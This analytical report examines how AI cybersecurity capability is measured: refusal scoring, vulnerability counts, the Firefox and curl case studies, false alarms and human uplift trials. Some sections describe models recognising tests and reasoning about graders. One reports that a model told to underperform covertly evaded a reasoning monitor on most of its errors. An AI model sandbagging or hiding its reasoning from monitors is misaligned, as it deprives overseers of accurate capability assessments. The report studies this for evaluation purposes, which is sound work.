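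Time limits can also make a score understate a model's ability. Fable 5 exceeded Endor Labs' 40-minute limit on 15 tasks, the most recorded on the benchmark. Its unfinished work passed the functional tests on four of those tasks and the security tests on two, so the limit prevented at most 13 security passes.

### When a refusal counts as a failure

Refusals usually lower a score because most tests count them as failures. Their effect depends heavily on the task. Fable 5 refused every Cybench attempt in tests by Kassianik and colleagues, but Compagna found no refusals in 200 repair tasks.

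For its biology tests, OpenAI publishes one score that counts refusals as failures and another that counts them as successes. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, leaves out refused questions. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores under all three methods. The middle column is calculated from OpenAI's two scores, and the last column gives the expert score that OpenAI uses as a threshold.

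| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63% | 86% | 90% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48% | 57% | 63% | 36% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 56% | 60% | 63% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 41% | 43% | 45% | 54% |

On the test of tacit knowledge, whether the model scores above or below the threshold depends on how refusals are counted. Excluding them is the most natural compromise, but it assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered. Counting them as successes gives a safe upper limit, but a model that refused every question would then score 100%. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes most of the large jumps in its scores to safety training rather than greater ability.

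A cleaner solution is to test a version of the model trained not to refuse. OpenAI did this for some harder biology tests. On one, which asked for predictions about a human protein, that version scored 0.35 and the ordinary model scored 0.40, so refusals evidently hadn't lowered the ordinary model's score. OpenAI reported the higher figure. Choosing the better of two noisy scores inflates the result a little, but both were well below the 0.60 threshold.

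### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Those tests measured behaviour, and a model that recognises such a test may behave better than usual. Recognition matters less in a CTF, because the instruction to find a flag already shows that it is a test.

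A capability score would be too low if the model deliberately underperformed on the test. OpenAI checked whether GPT-6 Astra could do this by telling it to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed in secret.

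The model did this only when instructed to, and there is no evidence that deliberate underperformance has lowered a published security score. Anthropic found no instance of it when monitoring Mythos 5 during internal use. But if monitors can miss most deliberate errors, finding none is only weak evidence that there were none.

A model may also score below its ability if it wrongly decides that a task is impossible and gives up. In a variant of ExploitGym that OpenAI uses to test whether models stay within bounds, GPT-6 Astra often considered whether the task was impossible by design.

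Awareness of the grader could inflate a model's score if the model learns to satisfy the grader in ways that do not help users. Anthropic saw more reasoning about grading while training Mythos 5 than with earlier models, but does not report how much this affected the model's security scores.

### A score lowered on purpose

Developers can also make a model worse at security work by changing what they train it on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to release the weights. On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks, and the released model solved 81%.

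The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, lowering its score from 90.5% to 81%. The released model was still far ahead of its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33.3%, but the cuts moved it below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

Unlike a score lowered by refusals or a faulty grader, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81% accurately measures the released model. It is misleading only as a measure of what Moonshot can build. AISI compares the model with Mythos 5 to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so part of that lag may reflect Moonshot's choice rather than its ability.

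## What do tests on real software and systems show?

Searching for unknown flaws in software that people currently use avoids several problems that distort benchmark scores. A model can't recall the fix for a flaw that nobody has found, and the software's maintainers can decide whether a reported flaw is real. But nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, so there is no maximum score. The number found also depends on how hard people search, so a reader comparing two models has to know what else changed between searches.

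### The surge in reported flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could fix important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

Outsiders can't check most of those findings, because companies usually keep a flaw secret until they fix it. Epoch AI instead counted the public CVE catalogue's entries from 21 major organisations, such as Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. The number of high and critical flaws, which score at least 7 on a ten-point severity scale, was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

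The same organisations' monthly total kept rising, to about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, according to a later update from Epoch AI (2026). Their highest before the announcement of Mythos Preview was about 490.

More recent figures cover every organisation that adds entries to the catalogue. The table uses monthly counts from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) and compares them with the 2025 average of 1,634 a month.

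| Month in 2026 | High and critical flaws | Multiple of the 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| February | 1,905 | 1.2 |
| March | 2,926 | 1.8 |
| April | 2,561 | 1.6 |
| May | 3,247 | 2.0 |
| June | 4,125 | 2.5 |
| July | 5,421 | 3.3 |
| August | 7,045 | 4.3 |
| September | 7,748 | 4.7 |
| October | 8,492 | 5.2 |
| November | 7,995 | 4.9 |

November brought the first fall since April, but one month is too little to show that the surge has peaked.

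Flaws are listed by month of publication, so one found in May might not appear until August. The rise in March came before Anthropic announced the model, but Anthropic was already using it to search for flaws. Organisations also differ in what they report. In 2024, for example, the Linux project began listing thousands of routine fixes as vulnerabilities, which raised the totals without any change in the software.

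### A better model or a bigger search?

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing when it introduced the model, so the partners got a new model and a much larger search budget at the same time. OpenAI started a similar programme in May, and Anthropic announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

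A rise of 262% means that May's count was 3.6 times the baseline. An older model could have produced the same count if organisations had spent 3.6 times as much on searching and the model had kept finding as many flaws per dollar. But the easiest flaws are found first, so an older model would probably have needed a larger increase in spending. Judging whether $100 million was enough would require knowing what these organisations spent on searching in 2025. Their 2026 spending is also uncertain, because partners may not have paid for their credits and may not have used them all.

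Older models could find many flaws. Anthropic reports that customers of its code-scanning product used Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a researcher with early access to Mythos Preview said that AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months if not years.

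The partners' accounts are favourable but not conclusive. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, said Mythos Preview was better than earlier models and helped it strengthen some of its best-tested code. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it was describing OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. As Epoch AI notes, Anthropic gave these companies free credits, so they aren't neutral.

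The security expert Bruce Schneier is much more sceptical, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it is "just not true" that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. He offers no measurements to support this, and the counts neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's claim. His complaint that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its results is better founded, although Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws.

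### Firefox before and after

When two models search the same program, their results can be compared with one less difference to account for. The best-known example is Firefox. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's announcement that work with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. That is about 12 times as many.

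The search with Opus 4.6 lasted two weeks, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150* (2026). Mozilla has not published the computing cost of either search. The method also changed between the searches. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that after Anthropic sent its first findings in February, Mozilla built its own scaffold, which ran many searches in parallel, each on one file, and had the model write and run test cases to check suspected bugs. Other software removed duplicates and passed the results to engineers.

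Mozilla first ran this scaffold with Opus 4.6, which also found an "impressive amount" of unknown flaws, before switching to Mythos Preview. The rise from 22 to 271 therefore reflects a better model, a better scaffold and probably a larger search. Mozilla credits both the models and its improved techniques.

Mozilla's figures for April allow a slightly closer comparison. It fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The total includes the 271 bugs credited to Mythos Preview, 41 reported by outsiders, and another 111 that Mozilla found itself. Roughly a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models in the same scaffold, and a third from other methods such as fuzzing (feeding a program automatically generated input until it crashes). Mythos Preview therefore accounts for about 308 of the fixes and other models for about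 37.

This ratio of eight to one is still not a fair measure of the models. Mozilla probably gave its newest model most of the computing time, which would inflate the ratio. But Opus 4.6 searched first, when the easier flaws had not yet been found, which would lower it. Anthropic directly compared the two models' exploits on Firefox, but nobody has published a similar comparison of how well they find flaws.

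Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases these ratings largely on the kind of crash, without building an exploit, and one high-severity flaw is usually not enough to compromise the browser. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws. The model's advantage over people was therefore speed and volume.

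### One flaw in curl

curl is a program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Its developers had already used several AI tools on it. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, these tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, including repairs for perhaps a dozen vulnerabilities.

Someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the developers a report. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, says in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, his team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives, because they concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI counts the ordinary bug as a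 fourth false positive.) The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and nearly all of them were real.

Stenberg concluded that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it was significantly better at finding flaws than the earlier tools, though he allowed that it might be a little better, or much better on other software. He still considers AI tools in general significantly better at finding flaws than any traditional code analyser.

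Epoch AI similarly regards curl as perhaps one of the hardest discovery tasks Mythos Preview had faced, and infers that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that the model could have found.

Later events weaken this inference. AISLE (2026), a startup that sells AI security software, reports that Stenberg's post prompted a wave of research, and that the next version of curl fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities. AISLE reported six of them. Most of the 18 were presumably in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it, so the scan missed many flaws that other people and tools could find.

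The same thing happened in August. On the 14th, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*, wrote that few reports were arriving and only three vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. Ten days later he announced that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find any more vulnerabilities. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, recounts that AISLE then submitted 29 reports, and that within days curl's team accepted six of them as low-severity vulnerabilities.

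Stanislav Fort works for AISLE, but curl's developers decided which findings counted, and Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE began. The comparison is still between whole systems, because Fort does not report which models AISLE used or what the search cost. Going second also favours AISLE, because the result shows flaws that the other tools missed but not how many of their earlier discoveries AISLE would have missed.

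Luna Tong of Anthropic later used the company's new OSS Scanner to find a flaw in curl that the curl team rated as high severity, according to Stenberg's *A UAF turned RCE*. As of May, the most recent flaw with that rating dated from October 2023. By November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year.

The May scan is therefore weak evidence about what Mythos Preview could find. One person ran it once, with an unknown budget, and a different prompt or a longer search might have found more. The scan does show that access to the model was not enough to find most of what was there.

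### Recognising a flaw and finding it

AISLE also tested whether the discoveries that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview required such an advanced model. According to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company gave eight small or cheap models the faulty function from the FreeBSD operating system, with some background on how the software uses it. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens.

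The models' results differed more on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. One small open-weight model worked out essentially the whole problem, while another classified the code as secure.

These tests don't measure whether a model can work out where to look, because AISLE had already chosen the function. Fort acknowledges that the tests do not show that small models could have made the discoveries on their own. But he argues that cheap models don't need to choose where to look, because a defender can afford to run them on everything.

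That works only if the models rarely raise false alarms. After a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort tested six models three times on each version. The models detected the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but they reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. Only one model was right every time.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, and a model flags every faulty function and two-thirds of the sound ones. Only 10 of its 6,670 reports would be correct. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably much lower, because a repaired function still looks a lot like the faulty one and the prompt encouraged the models to look for flaws. Even if the model flagged only 1% of the sound functions, about ten out of eleven reports would be wrong.

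AISLE's results in curl show that a complete system can overcome this problem by checking and filtering its models' findings, but not that the small models in Fort's test could do the same.

### What a false alarm costs

Mozilla points out that asking a model for a "problem" in some code takes little effort, but responding to the answer takes a lot of time and work. For each report, Stenberg has to verify the claim and judge how important it is. If the flaw is real, he also has to write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code, and explain it to the public. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl up 2026 summary* that curl was receiving more than one report a day in May 2026, four to five times the 2024 rate.

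A report can also describe a real problem but exaggerate it. The table shows how three sets of reports fared when people checked them.

| Search | Reports checked | Real problem | As serious as claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on open-source projects | 1,752 | 90.6% | 62.4% confirmed as high or critical |
| Mythos Preview on curl, May | 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 confirmed as a vulnerability |
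| OSS Scanner on curl, November | 45 | 41 of 45 | 5 of 45 confirmed as vulnerabilities |

The first row comes from Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did a small part. The third row looks worse than it would have earlier in the year because curl's developers had since raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg considers these reports high-quality but "way too eager" to call ordinary bugs vulnerabilities. One of the 45 reports was completely wrong, and its recommended change would have created the flaw it described.

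Severity ratings have the same weakness. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings nearly five months into the project (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Of the findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings, a somewhat lower share than in Anthropic's own checks.

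Garrity also doubts Anthropic's figure of about 90% for real flaws, because the ledger listed 245 findings as withdrawn and only 202 as fixed. This is a reason for caution, but more than three-quarters of the ledger's 2,736 findings were still with maintainers and had no confirmed repair, so the ratio of withdrawn to fixed findings could still rise or fall.

Several partners think Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than older models. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs with it and considers its false-positive rate lower than that of human testers. Anthony Grieco of Cisco said that it helps experienced staff reduce false positives. Epoch AI suggests that this is partly because the model is good at developing exploits, which lets it check its own findings. The same skill can help defenders set priorities. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks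 both reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which ones to repair.

None of these companies has published false-positive rates for an older model on the same code. The scaffold may explain much of the improvement. Older models such as GPT-4 raised too many false alarms to be useful at scale when Mozilla had them read code without running anything. Mozilla says that scaffolds that let the model test suspected bugs "completely changed" this, and it was already getting good results from Opus 4.6 before it had Mythos Preview.

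### AISI attacks its own cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI engineers looked for security mistakes in their own research platform and compared ways of using models to do so. The target was a separate copy of the platform that held no real data. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

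AISI tried three approaches. In the first, a coding agent read the source code and reported problems. In the second, an agent explored the running system by itself. In the third, a security researcher directed the model and approved each action.

Reading the source code was the easiest approach to set up and produced the most reports of high and critical problems. It also took the most human time. Many of the problems were less serious than the model rated them or impossible to exploit, and only AISI's most experienced engineers could tell which ones mattered.

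The other two approaches both found a mistake that let an ordinary user access other people's work. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found all five steps for less than £150 in tokens. The entire project cost less than £1,000 in tokens, excluding staff time, which probably cost far more.

AISI ran several frontier models and says all of them found something worth repairing, but it does not publish a score for each. The exercise is therefore better evidence about methods than about progress between models. It also gives a little evidence on detection, which Zero Energy could not test with human defenders. A basic commercial alert system did not flag any of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of its more aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to obtain login credentials.

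### Critical flaws in FFmpeg

The curl findings were mostly minor, but AI-assisted searches have also found critical flaws in widely used software. On 27 August 2026 Fort's company, AISLE, reported that its system had found six flaws of high or critical severity in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video and audio. One scored 9.8 on the ten-point severity scale, and another had been in the code for 19 years.

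Fort wrote in April that AISLE used a range of models and got its best results with ones from developers other than Anthropic. By then, AISLE's system had found a critical flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, so such discoveries did not begin with Mythos Preview. Without a matching search by an older model, the FFmpeg flaws can't show that models had improved. Successful searches also attract far more attention than unsuccessful ones, so a single case can't show how often such searches succeed.

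### Discovery on a fixed budget

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite security researcher, but that earlier models were already very good. It could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was on a fixed budget, because no unsaturated benchmark measured this and the field results came with a surge in spending.

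XBOW, whose private web-exploit test is part of Epoch AI's index, provides the closest thing to a fixed-budget result. Anthropic quotes the company as saying that Mythos Preview offers "absolutely unprecedented precision" for the same number of tokens. But XBOW's published benchmark result covers exploits, not the discovery of vulnerabilities.

Results also depend on whether the budget is set in tokens or money. Anthropic priced Mythos 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview and told users to expect similar or somewhat better results. A security team could therefore buy more than twice as many tokens for the same money, and might find more flaws even if the new model were no better at finding them.

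A budget that covers only tokens leaves out people's time. The researcher who spoke to Insurance Journal said that Mythos Preview could find more with a weaker prompt than earlier models could, which saves work before the search. Fewer false alarms would save work afterwards, and Epoch AI thinks this may be enough to make a practical difference, even if the model finds few flaws that older models would have missed.

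## Do better models make people better at the work?

If Mythos Preview's main benefit is saving people time, counting flaws will miss much of its value. Researchers have to compare people who work with the model and people who work without it. Uplift is the success rate of people working with the model minus the success rate of people working alone. Benchmarks don't measure uplift because they test only the model by itself.

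Suppose an analyst solves 60% of a set of tasks and a model solves 80%. If their failures are unrelated and the analyst always recognises a right answer, together they solve 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 92%, an uplift of 32 percentage points. With the same 80% model, an analyst who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones might gain nothing, or might waste so much time on bad suggestions that performance falls.

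Uplift can also occur without anyone learning anything. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that "uplift" usually means a change in human "capability or performance" due to AI access. A person who hands a whole task to an agent performs better but may not become more skilled.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices biology tasks to do on a computer. AI access raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI often scored close to or above AI systems working alone, so they may have gained partly by submitting the model's answers.

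### How a trial measures uplift

In a randomised trial of uplift, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without AI, because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a November 2025 hacking competition. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. But teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, and those that did may have been more skilled or more determined to begin with, so the 27-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much the agents helped.

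Even a randomised trial can miss a substantial effect if the trial is small. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. The median study the experts discussed had 110 participants. With 55 people in each group, a trial has a little under an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 75%, and would usually miss a rise of ten percentage points.

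The experts also described problems specific to AI. A developer may update the model halfway through a trial, and people in the control group may use AI anyway. Users also get better at using AI over time, so the same model might provide more uplift a year later.

### RAND's trial of chatbots in security

The best direct evidence on security uplift comes from a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three multi-step attack challenges (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half had access to AI, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Participants had up to eight hours.

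The increase in completion rates for whole challenges was generally not statistically significant. On the easiest challenge, AI access raised the rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder challenges, with or without AI.

The trial could have missed a real benefit on the easiest challenge. If half the participants were novices, each group had about 40 novices, so the 18-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The evidence that chatbots were not enough is stronger on the harder challenges, because nearly everyone who had them still failed.

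Novices gained most on the first questions in each challenge. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI helping them get started, through some combination of basic skills and motivation. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though neither speedup was significant.

Safeguards probably reduced the uplift. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial may understate how much the same models could help a user with fewer restrictions.

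### The same challenges with an agent

RAND then gave the challenges to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person provided minimal oversight, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

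Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that novices and technical users failed at in 2025. That is plausible for these challenges, because someone who would otherwise fail gains a great deal by delegating to an agent that succeeds, even without understanding the attack.

But the retest did not measure uplift, because no human participants were assigned to use Claude Code. RAND's researchers ran the agent, and they may have been better than a novice at noticing when it was stuck. One model also used progress another model had already made on the target system, so some successes may not have been independent solutions from the start.

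The comparison with the first study doesn't show why the results changed so much, either. RAND changed both the model and the form of the tool, and largely took people out of the loop. Two combinations that would help to separate these changes are missing:

| Models | People using chatbots | Agent working almost alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | Almost no completions of the harder challenges | Not tested |
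| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Not tested | Every challenge solved |

The better model probably explains some of the difference between RAND's two studies, since Opus 4.6 did far better on Cybench than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the first trial. But we can't tell from that gap how much it explains. The form of the tool would explain most of the difference if the 2025 models had also solved the challenges in Claude Code. If people had succeeded using Opus 4.6 as a chatbot, the better model would have been enough on its own.

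No randomised trial of security uplift seems to have appeared since RAND's. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026) defines "help" as what AI can do by itself. It tests agents on attack and repair tasks but doesn't measure whether they make people better at either.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help people with little laboratory experience do practical work. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and frontier models. Participants worked without human guidance in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models' safety filters were off.

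The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval includes success rates with AI from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

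That interval is wide because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the internet group's actual success rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

AI may have helped with individual tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. Hong and colleagues report a p-value of 0.059 from a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. The more common two-sided test would give about 0.1. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones.

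The participants' records may explain why the models did not help more. Models often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though the models could have examined pictures of their experiments.

The trial ended in August 2025, so its results don't show how much today's models would help. Later models may make fewer mistakes about sequences, and people may have become better at using them. But better benchmark scores alone don't prove that uplift has increased. METR (2026), in a post by a co-author of the trial, points out that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Participants could use o3, but the trial found no significant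 improvement on the core tasks.

Trials also take much longer than model release cycles. Four frontier models came out while this one was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, including preparation. The co-author proposes running a trial like this about every six months to check whether benchmark results still predict what people can do.

### Software developers who didn't want to work without AI

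METR's trials of experienced software developers are older and come from another field, but they show how AI adoption can undermine this kind of experiment. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

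METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports the results:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025 | Ten of the original 16 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

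Neither speedup in the follow-up is statistically significant on its own. The shift from 19% slower to 18% faster is larger than chance would usually produce (p is about 0.02 if the two estimates are independent). But the tools, tasks and pay also changed, so the shift doesn't measure how much the models improved.

METR thinks the follow-up underestimates the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. AI was probably most useful for the missing people and tasks. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to work without AI.

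This selection began in the first trial. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* describes a participant who did not want to risk having to do important or daunting tasks without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) later found some support for METR's concern in the follow-up data. The estimated speedup was 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers expected AI to shorten substantially.

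Measuring the time spent on each task has also become difficult, because developers who use agents often do something else while they wait. METR (2026) nevertheless says in its February progress report that recent models cause "material acceleration". That is probably right, but the conclusion relies on conversations with developers as well as the experiment, and METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge their speed.

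*Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports a much smaller experiment in which five researchers tried to reproduce 20 scientific papers. They, too, worked faster with agents. However, the participants were co-authors of the study, and the study didn't measure whether the reproductions were correct.

### What security professionals still had to do

There is no newer security trial, so the best evidence about stronger models comes from professionals' accounts. In May 2026, early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still considered human direction important. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported that security companies got the best results when experienced researchers guided the work, checked findings and picked out the flaws an attacker could exploit.

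Palo Alto Networks said the models had helped it find 75 bugs, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, but about 30% of the findings were false positives at first. Cisco wrote that models make plausible claims that are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, called a model "a brain without a body" that works best when directed by a person of matching skill. XBOW sells an AI penetration-testing product, so it benefits from the idea that a model alone is not enough, but Cisco and Palo Alto Networks describe the same need for checking.

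Using the tools also takes skill. According to Insurance Journal, Cisco's Anthony Grieco said organisations need enough computing power and a rigorous scaffold to get the most out of Mythos Preview. He compared an unprepared user to someone who has only ridden a bike getting into a Formula One car.

Software can take over some of this human work. Cisco got better results by having its system make checkable claims and then verify them. In October, *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) described an agent workflow that the researchers had used to find flaws in Windows drivers, the Linux kernel and web applications. They see agents as a way to reduce the human intervention needed to find vulnerabilities. But if agents take over checking, a professional's judgement adds less to the result, even if the team gets more done.

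### Who gains most?

Irregular concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex would particularly help moderately skilled operators, and would help experts with specific, narrow subtasks. This fits the test results, in which the model did well on individual security tasks but couldn't complete a whole operation, so its user had to provide the plan. A novice might not know enough to do that, while an expert would need less help with the individual steps.

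However, Irregular inferred this from tests of the model alone, and says its results measure "assisted reasoning capability, not real-world attack effectiveness". RAND's estimates suggest that novices benefit more, but the estimates are too uncertain to settle the question. Irregular's assessment may also be out of date, because GPT-6 Astra can complete many of the operations that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, so its users may need to plan less.

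The answer can also depend on the measure. In Hack The Box's competition, AI teams' lead over human-only teams in challenges solved was largest among lower-ranked teams, but their lead in speed was largest among elite teams. AI teams were 4.1 times as fast as human-only teams among the elite and 1.4 times as fast overall. The same selection problem applies to these figures.

Project Glasswing provides evidence from real software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that the average participating firm published about 4 internally discovered vulnerabilities per month before it got access to Mythos Preview and 32 per month afterwards. External reports roughly tripled. Vulnerabilities found only by outside researchers with no credited finds in 2024 quadrupled, while those involving previously credited researchers doubled.

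The faster rise among newcomers is consistent with AI making vulnerability research accessible to less experienced people. But someone without a credit in 2024 may still be an expert, and publicity about AI discoveries may have attracted new researchers. The firms' eightfold increase reflects both a better model and a larger search, so it is evidence that their security teams got more done, but it doesn't measure how much more each person could do because of the model.

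## Is ability also rising in other specialised fields?

A program can check most results in security research, so fast progress there might not carry over to work that needs an expert's judgement. Comparing fields is difficult because results can depend heavily on the scoring method. METR (2025) used both automatic tests and human review to score an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but human reviewers found none of its solutions ready to use without changes. Some lacked tests or documentation, and others were badly written.

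The model is old, but the scoring problem remains. Models may look more advanced in one field than in another partly because automated scoring misses faults that a person would reject.

### Routine work in AI research

In AI research, it is easy to see whether a training run crashed or finished, but it can take an expert days to judge whether an experiment answers an interesting question.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how well coding agents do on tasks the company's researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. A task counts as a success only if the agent finished it without human intervention.

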